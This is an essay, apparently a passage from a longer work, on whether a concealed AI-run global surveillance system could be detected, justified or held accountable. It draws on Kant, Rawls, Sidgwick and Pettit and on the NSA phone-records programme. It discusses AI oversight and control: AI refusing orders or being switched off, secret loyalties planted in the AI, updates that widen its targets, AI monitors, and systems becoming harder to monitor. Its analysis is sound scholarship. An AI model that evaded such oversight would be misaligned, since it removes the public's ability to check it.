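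Designers might train the AI to reject abusive orders but never reveal the system. Only the people who gave the orders would then know it had refused, and they could retrain it or switch it off. A human officer who refuses can resign and warn somebody else. Twenty-five thousand officers also have different consciences, whereas if one of 25,000 copies of an AI model accepted a bad order, the rest probably would too.

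### Traces that outsiders could find

Even if no insider talked, security researchers could examine the phones and apps, as Cure53 did with the Xinjiang police app. Outsiders could also notice the data traffic. A fairly low-quality video stream of one megabit per second amounts to nearly 11 gigabytes a day. Many people would notice if their phones sent that much, because their batteries would run down and their bills would go up. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be about 89 billion gigabytes a day, and network engineers would want to know where it was going. Collecting less data would make the surveillance less conspicuous but would also limit what it could detect.

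The computing would be hard to hide too. No government could conceal the $1.15 trillion a year that the freedom tag system would cost at $140 a person. A surveillance system that used people's own devices would be much cheaper, but even at 1 per cent of that sum, it would cost $11.5 billion a year for chips, buildings and electricity. A rich state could perhaps hide this for a while, as the United States hid its spy satellite agency.

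The watcher's successes could also reveal its existence. Suppose a simple recipe for a weapon is widely known, 8,200 people try it every year, and each would have a 1 per cent chance of success without policing. About 82 should succeed each year. The chance that none would is 0.99⁸²⁰⁰, or less than one in 10³⁵. Anybody who knew these figures and saw no successful attacks would conclude that something was stopping them. But plotters rarely disclose failed attempts, so outsiders would have little idea how many people had tried. They might well conclude that the recipe was wrong, unless a government laboratory tested it and found that it worked.

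Innocent people are more likely to compare notes. Three million disguised accidents a year would happen mostly to chemists, electricians and others whose work looks suspicious. If they happened to people at random, there would be only one for every 2,700 people, and they would disappear among ordinary breakdowns and lost parcels. Delivery companies look for missing parcels, manufacturers test faulty parts that customers return, and scientists repeat failed experiments, so they could find the pattern without suspecting that anyone was watching.

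The operators could make the pattern of failures harder to detect by interfering less often, but they would then have to let more doubtful cases go. A group of a hundred people and an AI might stay hidden for decades if it intervened only a few times a year. The system required by Bostrom's argument would have to intervene thousands of times a year and almost never miss a threat, and each intervention would cause a failure that somebody would need to explain.

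## Whether coercion must be public to be justified

A secret global police system that detected almost every plot would still be using force on people who had never heard of it. Bostrom's argument doesn't settle whether that could be justified.

Bostrom would let the system suppress only acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns, but he doesn't limit how it may suppress them. He adds that a supermajority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should condemn them too, so influential people's views count for more. Fairness would hardly justify this weighting, so he may be thinking partly of which bans a state could sustain in practice.

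Bostrom's remark that stabilization need not use "only fully legitimate means" concerns global governance, but the same reasoning applies to policing. The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what would prevent devastation, and an illegal wiretap can stop a bomber as surely as a legal one. The case for being able to stabilize the world therefore doesn't depend on legitimacy, meaning the right to rule rather than the power to do so, though the case for building and using such a system may well depend on it. Bostrom accepts that legitimate means may be attractive for other reasons, but he doesn't weigh those reasons.

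The supermajority cannot make up for this. Nearly everybody condemns burglary, but few would accept a police camera in the bedroom to prevent it. Similarly, 99 per cent of people could condemn bombing cities while half of them rejected the freedom tag. The operators of a hidden watcher could poll people about bombing, but they couldn't ask about the watcher without revealing it.

### Kant's test

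Immanuel Kant proposed a test for such cases in his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong, he held, if its maxim (the general policy behind it) is incompatible with publicity. If announcing a plan would make everybody oppose it, Kant reasoned, that must be because it threatens them all with injustice. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one lying between two parts of its territory. The large state could not announce this policy, because other small states would unite against it or rival powers would try to seize the small state first.

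A policy can pass Kant's test and still be unjust. Kant admits that anyone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide a plan, so a dictator with an unbeatable army could announce almost any plan.

Kant's test is also hypothetical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a policy passes if it could survive being known, whether or not anybody publishes it. Actual publicity is stricter because it requires people to know the policy enforced on them. A concealed watcher fails this stricter requirement but might pass Kant's test.

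Kant himself proposes one secret article, although he calls a secret article in a public agreement a contradiction. In *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to the essay, he suggests that states armed for war secretly agree to consult philosophers about the conditions for peace. The only reason for secrecy is that rulers would find it humiliating to seek advice from their subjects. The proposal seems to be partly a joke, since he published it.

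Suppose the operators of a secret surveillance system announced that they were monitoring everyone through their phones and disguising their interventions as accidents. Plotters would leave their phones at home, and many innocent people would demand an end to the monitoring. The policy therefore seems to fail the test of publicity. But a surprise raid on the mafia would also fail that test, and hardly anyone thinks such a raid is unjust.

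A worse problem with Kant's examples is that the result depends on whether other people are strong enough to resist. If nobody could evade the watcher or shut it down, its operators could safely announce it, and it would pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, by this logic, the stronger a despot is, the more policies will pass. One solution is to imagine an ideal, rational public and ask whether it would accept the policy on its merits. The test then no longer favors the strong, but it also no longer settles much by itself, because people have to argue about what a rational public would accept.

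### When disclosure would defeat the policy

The philosopher David Luban took up these difficulties in *The Publicity Principle* (1996). He begins with Kant's appeal to people to think for themselves, which they can hardly do about a policy they have never heard of.

Luban deals with cases like the surprise raid by applying the test to the general type of policy. The police may keep the date secret as long as their general policy on surprise raids could survive being known.

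The trouble is that almost any policy will pass if its defenders describe it vaguely enough. Here are three descriptions of the same watcher:

- "We will intercept this parcel at noon tomorrow." Disclosure would ruin the plan, but only in the way it would ruin any raid.
- "We monitor everyone through their phones and disguise our interventions as accidents." Disclosure would help some plotters and anger many other people.
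- "A secret body may do whatever is necessary to prevent mass murder." Disclosure would do little damage, because a plotter couldn't work out what to avoid. But this would also cover secret executions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant's test does not specify the right level of detail. A reasonable minimum would be enough detail for people to object to what might happen to them. They would need to know whom the system watches, what it may do to them, and what they can do if it makes a mistake. The second description covers part of this, and the third covers hardly any of it.

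Luban also makes a suggestion about why disclosure would defeat a policy. He thinks the defeat is evidence of injustice only if people would have at least partly good moral grounds for whatever they did to cause it. A bomber who leaves a phone at home has no such grounds, whereas a voter who objects to secret monitoring may have excellent ones. Applied to the main reasons for hiding the watcher, this gives:

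| Reason for secrecy | What disclosure might cause | Evidence of injustice? |
|---|---|---|
| The warning signs reveal how to make the weapon | More people could make it | No |
| Plotters would adapt | Some would escape | No |
| Some states would refuse to take part | They would block the system | Yes, if they were protecting their citizens' rights |
| People would become guarded | They would avoid lawful reading and conversation | Yes, if their fear was reasonable |
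| Somebody might seize the system | A coup leader would look for the controls | No, but voters might also want to dismantle something so easy to abuse |

The first two problems usually justify hiding only the methods. The operators need to hide the watcher's existence mainly to avoid the other reactions in the table, which people often have good grounds for. So the more a watcher needs to be a deep secret, the worse it tends to do under Luban's version of the test.

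A surveillance system that worked only through phones would be an exception, because a plotter who knew about it could evade it. But disclosing such a system would both help plotters and anger voters, and its operators might cite the plotters when they were really worried about the voters. They could check their motives by asking whether they would still keep the system secret if they could tell every voter without any plotter finding out. If they would, plotters are not their only reason for secrecy.

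There is also an option between announcing surveillance and hiding it. American agencies sometimes give what lawyers call a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists because even admitting its existence would reveal too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a policy of giving such responses can pass Kant's test, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for them and there are procedural checks. A legislature could pass a public law that allows hidden monitoring for weapons of mass destruction and lets the government refuse to say whether it has built the system. The law would have to state what the system could do to people. The system would lose some of its advantage, because cautious plotters would take precautions in case it existed. But voters would know that they might be watched, and could repeal the law.

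### Rules that people actually know

A government can meet the demand for actual publicity and still do some of its work in secret. Donohue (2019), in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy*, distinguishes secrecy about how officials reach a decision from secrecy about the law that results. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 agreed to keep their debates secret. James Madison later said that no constitution would have been adopted if they had debated in public, because members would have felt bound to defend their first opinions. But the delegates published the finished document, and the states could reject it. By the same reasoning, a committee could design a monitoring system in private, as long as it published the rules before anyone enforced them.

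The political philosopher John Rawls made publicity a condition of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society together, on the assumption that everyone would know what those principles were. *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (Eggleston 2013) quotes his point that everyone might understand and follow a principle without this fact being "widely known or explicitly recognized". Rawls wanted the shared recognition too, because he thought it would make cooperation more stable. The rules would still not be public in his sense if every citizen privately suspected they were being watched but nobody would mention it.

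Rawls was writing about principles for a society's main institutions, so his condition would not require the police to disclose every stakeout. But a body that could watch everyone and stop anything they do would surely be one of those institutions. Citizens who didn't know about it could debate their constitution without realizing that it left out the most powerful part of their government.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller makes a more practical argument in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He tells the story of a well-meaning king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight different ways. In one, Rex writes a code for deciding his subjects' disputes but keeps it a state secret, and his subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot find out. Fuller concludes that publication is one of eight requirements that a system of rules must meet to count as law. He argues that publishing laws is useful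 even though few people read them, because others copy those who do, critics can attack bad laws, and anyone can check whether officials follow the rules.

The law against blowing up cities is already public, so a bomber could not object, on Fuller's grounds, that it was never published. The watcher's secret rules would mainly concern when to intervene. Manes cites the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's distinction between "conduct rules", which are addressed to the public, and "decision rules", which are addressed to officials. An advocate of secret policing could argue that only conduct rules need to be published, and that a concealed watcher merely enforces a long-established and well-known one.

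This works for the guilty but not for the innocent. No published law bans the work of the chemist whose experiments the watcher keeps spoiling, but the secret decision rule has the same effect on her as a secret ban. On the earlier estimate of more than 36 innocent people for every plotter, most of the people the watcher acted against would be in something like her position.

Secret rules already cause a milder version of this problem. According to Manes, the US government had reportedly put about 680,000 people on a watch list as known or suspected terrorists, and for years it tried to keep the rules for the list secret. Some of those people were also on the No-Fly List, which bans people from flying. Someone who can't find out why officials put them on such a list can't easily show that the officials made a mistake. But unlike the chemist, who thinks she is bad at chemistry, a traveller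 who can't board a plane at least knows that something has happened and can hire a lawyer.

Manes and Donohue disagree about whether secret rules are law. Manes counts a general rule as law if the relevant officials treat it as binding, even if nobody else has seen it. He chose this definition so that he could examine whether secret law is ever justified without ruling it out from the start. Donohue argues that a legal system that hides its law from the public can't be said to exist, even on a positivist view, which identifies law by social facts and not by its moral quality. The watcher would govern by secret law on Manes's definition and without law on Donohue's, but neither definition would give it a right to govern.

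Manes notes that Fuller thought governments might sometimes have to keep a law secret out of "grim necessity". A black ball might well create such a necessity, but it would have to make the secrecy necessary, not just the policing.

### Authority that nobody can recognize

Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate when it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. For example, a patient may do better by following a doctor's instructions than by guessing at a treatment. In a 2006 article he added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, since patients who can't tell doctors from quacks will follow good advice only by luck.

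A concealed watcher couldn't have this kind of authority, however wise it was. It makes some actions fail, as a locked door does, but it gives people no instructions to follow and doesn't help them act on better reasons.

Defenders of secret policing could reply that the watcher doesn't need authority. A passer-by who tackles a gunman has no authority over him, and we don't ask the passer-by to publish any rules first. This seems right about the rescue itself, since someone who really is about to commit mass murder has no complaint if the watcher stops him. But the watcher also spends years observing a whole population and decides by general rules whom to stop. Governments do this, and it needs more justification than a single rescue.

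### Esoteric morality

Henry Sidgwick argued almost the opposite of Kant's view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he judged actions by how much happiness they produce, and he thought some acts might be right only if they were kept secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his contrast between celibacy and lying. Society would collapse if everyone were celibate, but people can safely say that celibacy is permissible, because most of them will want to marry anyway. Some lies also do good, but if everyone openly accepted this, people would become less reluctant to lie and would do it far too often. A utilitarian might therefore tell a useful lie while publicly condemning lying.

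According to Sidgwick, the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be "kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call this kind of morality esoteric, because only a few people are supposed to know what it really permits.

His reasoning applies fairly well to a concealed watcher. One watcher that stopped only mass murder might do a lot of good. But if governments came to accept hidden watchers, many would build their own and use them against strikers and journalists. Keeping the first one secret would avoid setting that example.

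Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), arguing that if results determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do or recommend openly. They think this also explains how people can accept such a theory while disapproving of some of what it implies. On this view, someone could believe that a particular hidden watcher was justified and still want the public to condemn all of them.

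Philosophers have often tried to rule out esoteric morality by definition. Eggleston quotes Kurt Baier's claim that the phrase is "a contradiction in terms", and reports Samuel Scheffler's reply that this only changes the labels. If "morality" has to be public, people can still ask whether to follow morality or the theory that produces better results. Eggleston himself argues that it is unreasonable to reject a moral theory because it implies that some people should not believe it, since the true theory might have that inconvenient implication.

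Eggleston may be right about moral theories. A claim about what is right can be true whether or not anyone believes it, just as a claim about chemistry can. Unlike a claim, though, a police force acts on people, and they may be entitled to an explanation from it. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still insist that coercive institutions be public.

Brad Hooker, whom de Lazari-Radek and Singer criticize, defends a more demanding view in his reply, *Publicity in morality*. Like them, he cares about results, but he uses results to choose rules, which must be suitable for people to know widely, teach to children and use to justify themselves to others. If officials everywhere learned the rule "build a hidden watcher whenever you are sure it will do good", many of those who felt sure would be wrong. The rule looks sensible only if one assumes that few others will follow it.

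Sidgwick partly concedes this point. In a society of only enlightened utilitarians, he says, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would do harm if others in the same position lied too, because they would all reason the same way. Governments considering a hidden watcher are in a similar position, since each might conclude that its own would be harmless as long as nobody copied it, and none could see that the others were reaching the same conclusion. Secrecy keeps a practice rare only if others would learn it by imitation rather than think of it themselves. If ten governments each built a hidden watcher, and each watcher had an independent 10 per cent chance of falling into an abuser's hands, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

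Bernard Williams objected to the attitude behind esoteric morality. He called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor, because an elite runs society by one set of principles while everyone else lives by another. Luban thinks Sidgwick went further, because colonial subjects at least knew there was a governor, whereas Sidgwick wanted to hide even the fact that the elite was hiding its principles. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism", a term that also fits a watcher whose existence is kept secret.

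A utilitarian can answer that Williams has only given the arrangement an unpleasant name, and can ask who has lost anything if the governor's secret principles really do make everyone happier. Williams's supporters would say that the subjects have lost their standing as people to whom others owe reasons. Parents also hide things from small children for their own good, but the children can ask about it once they grow up. People under a concealed watcher would never be able to ask.

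### Whether secrecy gives better results

Even someone who cares only about results has reasons to distrust deep secrets. According to Pozen, the main benefits of government secrecy are that it can keep information from enemies, let officials speak frankly, protect people's privacy and spare officials the work of deciding what to publish. Hiding the existence of a secret adds little to most of these benefits. US Supreme Court judges still seem to speak freely when they discuss cases in private, even though everyone knows that these discussions happen. People who worry about privacy want the government to hide their personal data but publish its rules for collecting such data.

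The case for deep secrecy is stronger where outsiders could ruin a policy just by knowing about it. In Pozen's more innocent example, health officials might say nothing at first about an outbreak of an unknown virus, to avoid a panic, and the virus might then turn out to be harmless. But he thinks the utilitarian defence of this kind of secrecy depends on two doubtful assumptions: that officials will pursue their goal better without outside advice, and that they have chosen the right goal. Health officials may know more than anyone else about viruses, but they have no special skill in deciding whether it is better to prevent a panic or to let people take their own precautions.

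Deep secrets can also come out in more damaging ways. An official who objects to a shallow secret can complain to many colleagues without giving it away, but one who objects to a deep secret may have nobody to tell except the press. Pozen thinks something like this happened with Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who phoned the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program. People also tend to feel more cheated by a revelation that nothing had prepared them for.

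An advocate of an AI watcher can answer some of these objections. The AI probably wouldn't leak the program to the press, and few goals are less controversial than preventing mass murder. But the watcher's operators would also have to decide how many innocent people's work to spoil for a slightly better chance of stopping a plot. Reasonable people would disagree about that, and the operators would decide it for all of them without hearing from anyone whose work they had spoiled.

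Pozen concludes that the utilitarian case for a general practice of keeping deep secrets is weak, and that people should be very sceptical of any particular deep secret. He doesn't claim that such secrets always do harm, so a watcher could still be a genuine exception. But only its operators could say so, and the operators of a bad watcher would make the same claim.

### Ten massacres

Suppose a concealed watcher has stopped ten massacres and told no one. Each would have killed 3,000 people, about as many as the attacks of September 2001, so 30,000 people are alive because of it. The watcher has sometimes suspected innocent people but has wronged none of them, perhaps because it always waited until it was certain or secretly made up for any loss.

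A utilitarian like Sidgwick would probably approve of the watcher, at least if an open system would have saved fewer people. Fuller could offer the ten plotters little defense, because they broke a published law. On Raz's account, the watcher had no authority over anybody, but it can claim the same excuse as the passer-by who tackles a gunman. Under Luban's version of Kant's test, the watcher's silence counts against it if it feared that voters would shut it down for good reasons, but is no evidence of injustice if telling people would have helped only murderers. Rawls's condition is the hardest to satisfy, because nobody recognized the watcher as part of their society's institutions.

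Nearly everyone can agree that it was right to stop the ten massacres. They disagree about whether it was right to maintain a system that watched everybody and to keep it secret for so long.

The good record doesn't settle this, because whoever started the watcher couldn't have known how it would turn out. Suppose it intervened against 36 innocent people for every plotter, as in the earlier estimate, and each intervention had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm. The chance of getting through all 360 interventions against innocent people without seriously harming anyone is 0.99³⁶⁰, or less than 3 per cent. A watcher with a clean record was therefore either extremely careful or very lucky. Similarly, we think it is wrong to drive home drunk even if the driver hits no one and so, in a sense, wrongs nobody.

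Defenders of secret policing might say that people would have agreed to it if anyone had asked them. Pozen accepts that the public can authorize a system of secrets in advance, without knowing what the secrets will be, and judge the results later. He also thinks officials may sometimes act on a well-founded belief that people would have approved. But he argues that this reasoning fails for deep secrets. Officials can't test their belief without making the secret shallower, and a public that authorized policies it could never learn about, check or influence would be giving up self-government rather than delegating part of it. In the case of the ten massacres, people looking back would be approving a watcher with a perfect record, whereas beforehand they would have been choosing one whose record nobody could predict and which they could never inspect.

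The hardest version of the case compares the hidden watcher with an open one that would have stopped only nine of the massacres. Publicity would then have led to 3,000 more deaths. Sidgwick's followers would say that no principle about publishing rules is worth that many deaths, and it is difficult to tell the families otherwise. But free societies already accept similar losses when they make the police get warrants and let suspects see lawyers, knowing that some murderers will escape as a result. They do so partly because they expect unchecked police forces to do more harm over time, and partly because people think they have a right to such protections.

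The ten massacres are also far smaller than the danger Bostrom has in mind. He writes in an endnote that even the September 2001 attacks are "insignificantly small-scale" by the standards of his paper. The 30,000 people saved are about one forty-thousandth of the 1.23 billion deaths that would count as devastation. If the tenth plotter had a pathogen that could kill a billion people, publicity would lead to a billion deaths instead of 3,000. A publicity requirement with no exceptions would be very hard to defend in that case, which Fuller's "grim necessity" would fairly describe.

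But necessity excuses only as much secrecy as it requires. The watcher's operators would have to show that the tenth plotter would have escaped even if they had kept only their methods secret, or had worked under a public law that left people unsure whether the system existed. They would have to show the same for the eleventh plotter. If they could now reveal the general policy without helping anyone build a weapon, they would have no excuse for keeping it secret. Ten prevented massacres would be a strong argument for letting them continue, and they could make that argument to the people they had been watching.

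## Accountability without a public

People who heard that the watcher had prevented ten massacres would want to know whether it was true and what else the watcher had done. An ordinary police force has to answer such questions, but the operators of a concealed watcher would answer only if they chose to.

### Who has to explain, and to whom

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces the idea of accountability back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William the Conqueror required every property holder in England to declare what they owned, which his agents listed in the Domesday Books. Subjects then accounted to the king, whereas authorities are now supposed to account to citizens. A secret global police force would restore the medieval arrangement, since it would keep records on everyone without anyone keeping records on it.

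Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be informal: many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people compensation, and bad publicity can end an official's career. But some consequence must be possible, or the actor is only supplying information. Openness alone is not enough, because a government can publish thousands of documents that nobody with any power examines.

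| Part | Acknowledged police force | Watcher run by a hidden team | AI that answers to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The force and its officers | A team the public has never heard of | An AI nobody suspects |
| Forum | Courts, legislature, press | Perhaps one superior in the government | None |
| Duty to explain | Set by public law | Whatever the superior demands | None |
| Questions and judgement | Open to anyone with a complaint | Only from the superior | None |
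| Consequences | Compensation, dismissal, repeal of the law | The superior could close the project | None |

Elsewhere, Bovens allows that a forum can be less tangible, such as God or a person's own conscience. An AI that kept re-examining its own decisions would have a forum of this kind, and might well behave better as a result. But the AI would be judging itself, so people would have no more reason to trust it than before.

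### The argument in steps

The case against a concealed watcher can start from three premises:

1. A system that watches everybody is acceptable only if it keeps to its purpose and has safeguards against capture.
2. Other people can rely on this only if somebody outside the system can check it.
3. Nobody outside a concealed watcher can check it.

The first three premises imply that nobody outside could rely on the watcher. But the watcher might still be keeping to its purpose, so the conclusion that it is unacceptable requires a fourth premise, that nobody should hold so much power over people who cannot rely on its limits.

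A defender of the watcher would attack the fourth premise. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning that officials behave well, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning that somebody can call them to account. The defender could say that only the virtue matters, because a watcher that stops only mass murderers does no harm by going uninspected, just as a sound bridge holds whether or not an engineer has inspected it.

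That is true of the bridge, but people have to decide whether to drive across it before they know it is sound. Suppose 80 per cent of concealed watchers would behave well, and an inspector would catch 90 per cent of the bad ones and never accuse a good one. If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the chance that the watcher is good rises from 80 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent. Without an inspector it stays at 80 per cent, however many years go by, because the public would hear nothing whether the watcher behaved well or badly.

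The operators would know more than the public, but perhaps not enough to tell whether the AI was behaving well. They might believe it was even if somebody had planted a secret loyalty in it or an update had gradually widened its targets.

According to this reply, assurance is valuable only for finding and correcting bad watchers. If everyone knew that no watcher would ever misbehave, inspectors would be unnecessary. Some philosophers think, however, that even a perfectly behaved watcher would wrong the people under it.

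### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" idea of freedom. On this view, people are unfree if somebody can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider holds the reins. Laws can be compatible with freedom only if lawmakers have to take account of people's interests and people can contest the lawmakers' decisions.

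Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that wishes people well. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that, if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that pets are still pets even if their owners are kind. He thinks people would be unfree even if the AI asked what they wanted and listened to the answer, because they could not stop it if they disagreed. They would lack the ultimate check that citizens have on a government, which is the ability to overthrow it.

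A concealed watcher would defeat what Pettit calls the "eyeball test", which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow explains that the test shows directly whether people *feel* dominated, but shows whether they *are* dominated only if they have an accurate sense of their relationships. People under a concealed watcher would pass the test easily, since they could not feel intimidated by something they had never heard of.

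Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good God would dominate people in the same way, yet that seems a strange reason to hope God doesn't exist. Luck also imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every alien civilization that might become a rival. An AI that could stop this would be better than one that could never act against human interests. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible, but not so much that nobody could stop them when it was right to. Parents have this kind of power over children, and few people want to abolish it.

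Luck is right that domination can't settle the matter by itself, because anyone who thinks the police should be able to stop a bomber already accepts some domination. But his conclusion applies only to the right kind of master, and he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be one. The comparison with parents also helps his opponents, because teachers, doctors and courts can intervene when a parent is cruel, while nobody could intervene against a concealed watcher or find out that there was a reason to.

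### A state that nobody can check

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, prefers a less demanding idea of freedom than Pettit's. Nobody can remove every possibility of wrongful interference, so he is concerned with the risk of it. His idea is more favourable to a concealed watcher, because one that was very unlikely to misbehave would take away little freedom in this sense and might add some by preventing bombings.

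But Lazar does not think a low risk is enough. He asks what people use power for, how they use it, and whether they have the right to it. A watcher that prevents massacres does well on the first question. The second requires limits, rules that people know in advance, and some way to challenge decisions. For anyone who governs, the third requires democratic authorization. Lazar imagines a state that always uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens cannot find out whether it follows proper procedures or has any right to rule. He thinks such a state would be illegitimate almost by definition. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those in power meet the standards, but need not be able to work out every detail of what they do.

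One of his reasons concerns equality, which he thinks depends partly on how people understand their relations with each other. People who can't tell whether their rulers treat them as equals don't have an equal relationship with those rulers. Another reason is that authorizing a government resembles giving consent, and people can't give or withdraw informed consent to something they know nothing about.

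Lazar also describes a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of their names. When one of them tells a resident to pick up somebody else's litter, the resident cannot tell whether the order is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority. This example has less force against a watcher that never gives orders, but the point about consent applies fully to such a watcher.

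He allows that a good enough end could justify power that fails these tests, provided that no less objectionable means would work about as well, but he thinks something wrong would remain even then. In his view, if somebody uses power for a good reason but without authority, the person subjected to it may have no valid complaint. Everybody else does, because together they have the right to decide who governs them. The ten plotters' neighbours could therefore complain that nobody had asked them about the watcher, even though the plotters could not complain about being stopped.

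Mokrosinska's *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) allows much more secrecy. She argues that democratic decisions bind people because of how they are made, whatever they contain. Citizens can therefore authorize a policy without knowing its contents, as long as they have approved the procedure and the limits. But she accepts this only for shallow secrets, where people know that a programme exists but not what it involves. If they don't know it exists, they can't obey an instruction to leave it alone or demand that anyone account for it.

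She considers the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb in secret to protect a democracy. She thinks this could at most be "justified wrongdoing", like breaking into a stranger's car to get an accident victim to hospital. On her view, then, the operators of a secret surveillance system might have an excellent excuse, but would lack democratic authority.

### The NSA's phone records

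The American government's bulk collection of phone records shows how well insiders can judge a secret surveillance programme when hardly anyone outside can question it. The NSA began collecting the records in late 2001 on the president's authority, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court took over authorizing the programme in May 2006. The NSA gathered the times, lengths and phone numbers of nearly all calls handled by certain companies, but not what the callers said. Before analysts could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analysts could then look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts, with no overlaps, one search could reach more than a million numbers.

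The court had to renew its permission about every 90 days, and did so roughly 28 times before Snowden's leak. But it did not write an opinion explaining why it thought the programme legal until August 2013, twelve weeks after the leak, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). The board is an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes. The court had given the programme some scrutiny, since its orders set detailed rules and the government had relied on an earlier opinion about internet records. But the judges normally heard only from the government. Former judges told the board that hearing opposing views would have greatly improved their decisions on new programmes.

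The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the NSA's bulk metadata collection programme had no adequate legal basis. The statute let the FBI obtain existing business records that were relevant to an investigation. The programme collected everyone's records before there was any specific investigation, required companies to supply new ones every day, and gave them to the NSA. Congress had twice extended the statute without changing it, which the government's defenders took as approval. The board disagreed, partly because voters could not hold their representatives responsible for an interpretation they didn't know about. Two of the board's five members did not think the programme was illegal, according to a newspaper account quoted in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection program is illegal and should end* (2014).

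Over the years the government had also reported a series of rule breaches to the court. The board found no bad faith, and blamed the breaches on the programme's technical complexity and vast scope. This weakens the case for relying on the good character of a watcher's operators. The programme only kept lists of calls, and a system that interpreted everybody's behaviour would be far more complicated.

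The board could not identify any threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to an investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Senator Patrick Leahy (2014) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a review group appointed by the president had also found the programme inessential. A narrower programme replaced it in 2015. The board reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

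The case shows that a programme of little value, on a doubtful legal basis, can pass repeated internal reviews for years. It does not show that hidden surveillance is useless. Footage of somebody building a bomb is much better evidence than a list of phone calls, and when plots are rare even a good programme will have few successes.

The board's investigation also shows that outsiders can evaluate a secret programme without giving away its methods, because the board reached its verdict by reading classified files and questioning officials. However, thirteen senators asked for it only after the leak. The board could not have started much sooner, since it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office only a week before the first news story.

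An acknowledged regime can therefore lose its overseers too. It happened again in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members and left it with one member, too few for a quorum. But the vacancies were public, so journalists could report them and the dismissed members could go to court. If a secret regime lost its overseers, the public would not know they had ever existed.

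### A committee that knows

The operators of a concealed watcher could tell a few trusted outsiders about it. If those outsiders could question the operators and shut the watcher down, it would be accountable in Bovens's sense, though only to them. This is an exception to the third premise of the argument.

A committee would not add much to the risk of exposure. At the leak rate Grimes estimated from the NSA's PRISM programme, adding 50 committee members and staff to 100 insiders would raise the chance of a leak from 0.04 to 0.06 per cent a year. At the much higher rate he estimated from the FBI's laboratory, the chance would rise from 2.4 to 3.6 per cent a year, and the half-life of the secret would fall from about 29 years to 19. This assumes that politicians are no more likely to leak than staff.

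The committee could also learn a lot from a small sample. In an earlier example, a hidden watcher interfered with innocent people about 300,000 times a year. Suppose one in a thousand of these interventions was a deliberate abuse. A committee that read 3,000 randomly chosen files, or 1 per cent of the total, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But sampling works only if the operators record every intervention honestly, and they would be most tempted to leave out the abuses.

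Mokrosinska points out that such committees usually depend on officials to hand over information, and that they work in private, so somebody has to watch them as well. She reports proposals to include opposition politicians, as in Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee, and to have a second body review the committee's work. Other proposals would keep committees small, so that officials have less excuse to worry about leaks, and give committees the power to demand documents, which would make them harder to ignore.

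These remedies work better for a known agency than for a hidden one. If a spy agency refuses to hand over its files, its overseers can complain publicly without saying what is in them. The overseers of a hidden agency would have to keep quiet or expose the whole system, and its operators might reasonably doubt that the overseers would ever expose it. The system could instead require a key that the overseers had to renew every month. But they would know that withholding the key might let a bomber succeed, so they would probably keep renewing it.

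Innocent people also couldn't bring their complaints to the committee. The committee would read in her file that the chemist whose experiments kept failing had been getting close to a weapon, and she couldn't give her side.

The committee would also have to represent the whole world. A committee of American politicians would represent only about 4 per cent of the people under surveillance. An international one would represent more of them, but some of its members would come from governments that wanted to stop the watcher or use it themselves.

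### Machines as overseers

An AI overseer could read all 300,000 files instead of a sample, and would be unlikely to leak them to the press. The designers could have a different company build it to reduce the chance that it shared the surveillance system's faults. However, researchers who tested leading AI systems in 2026 found that the systems were becoming harder to monitor.

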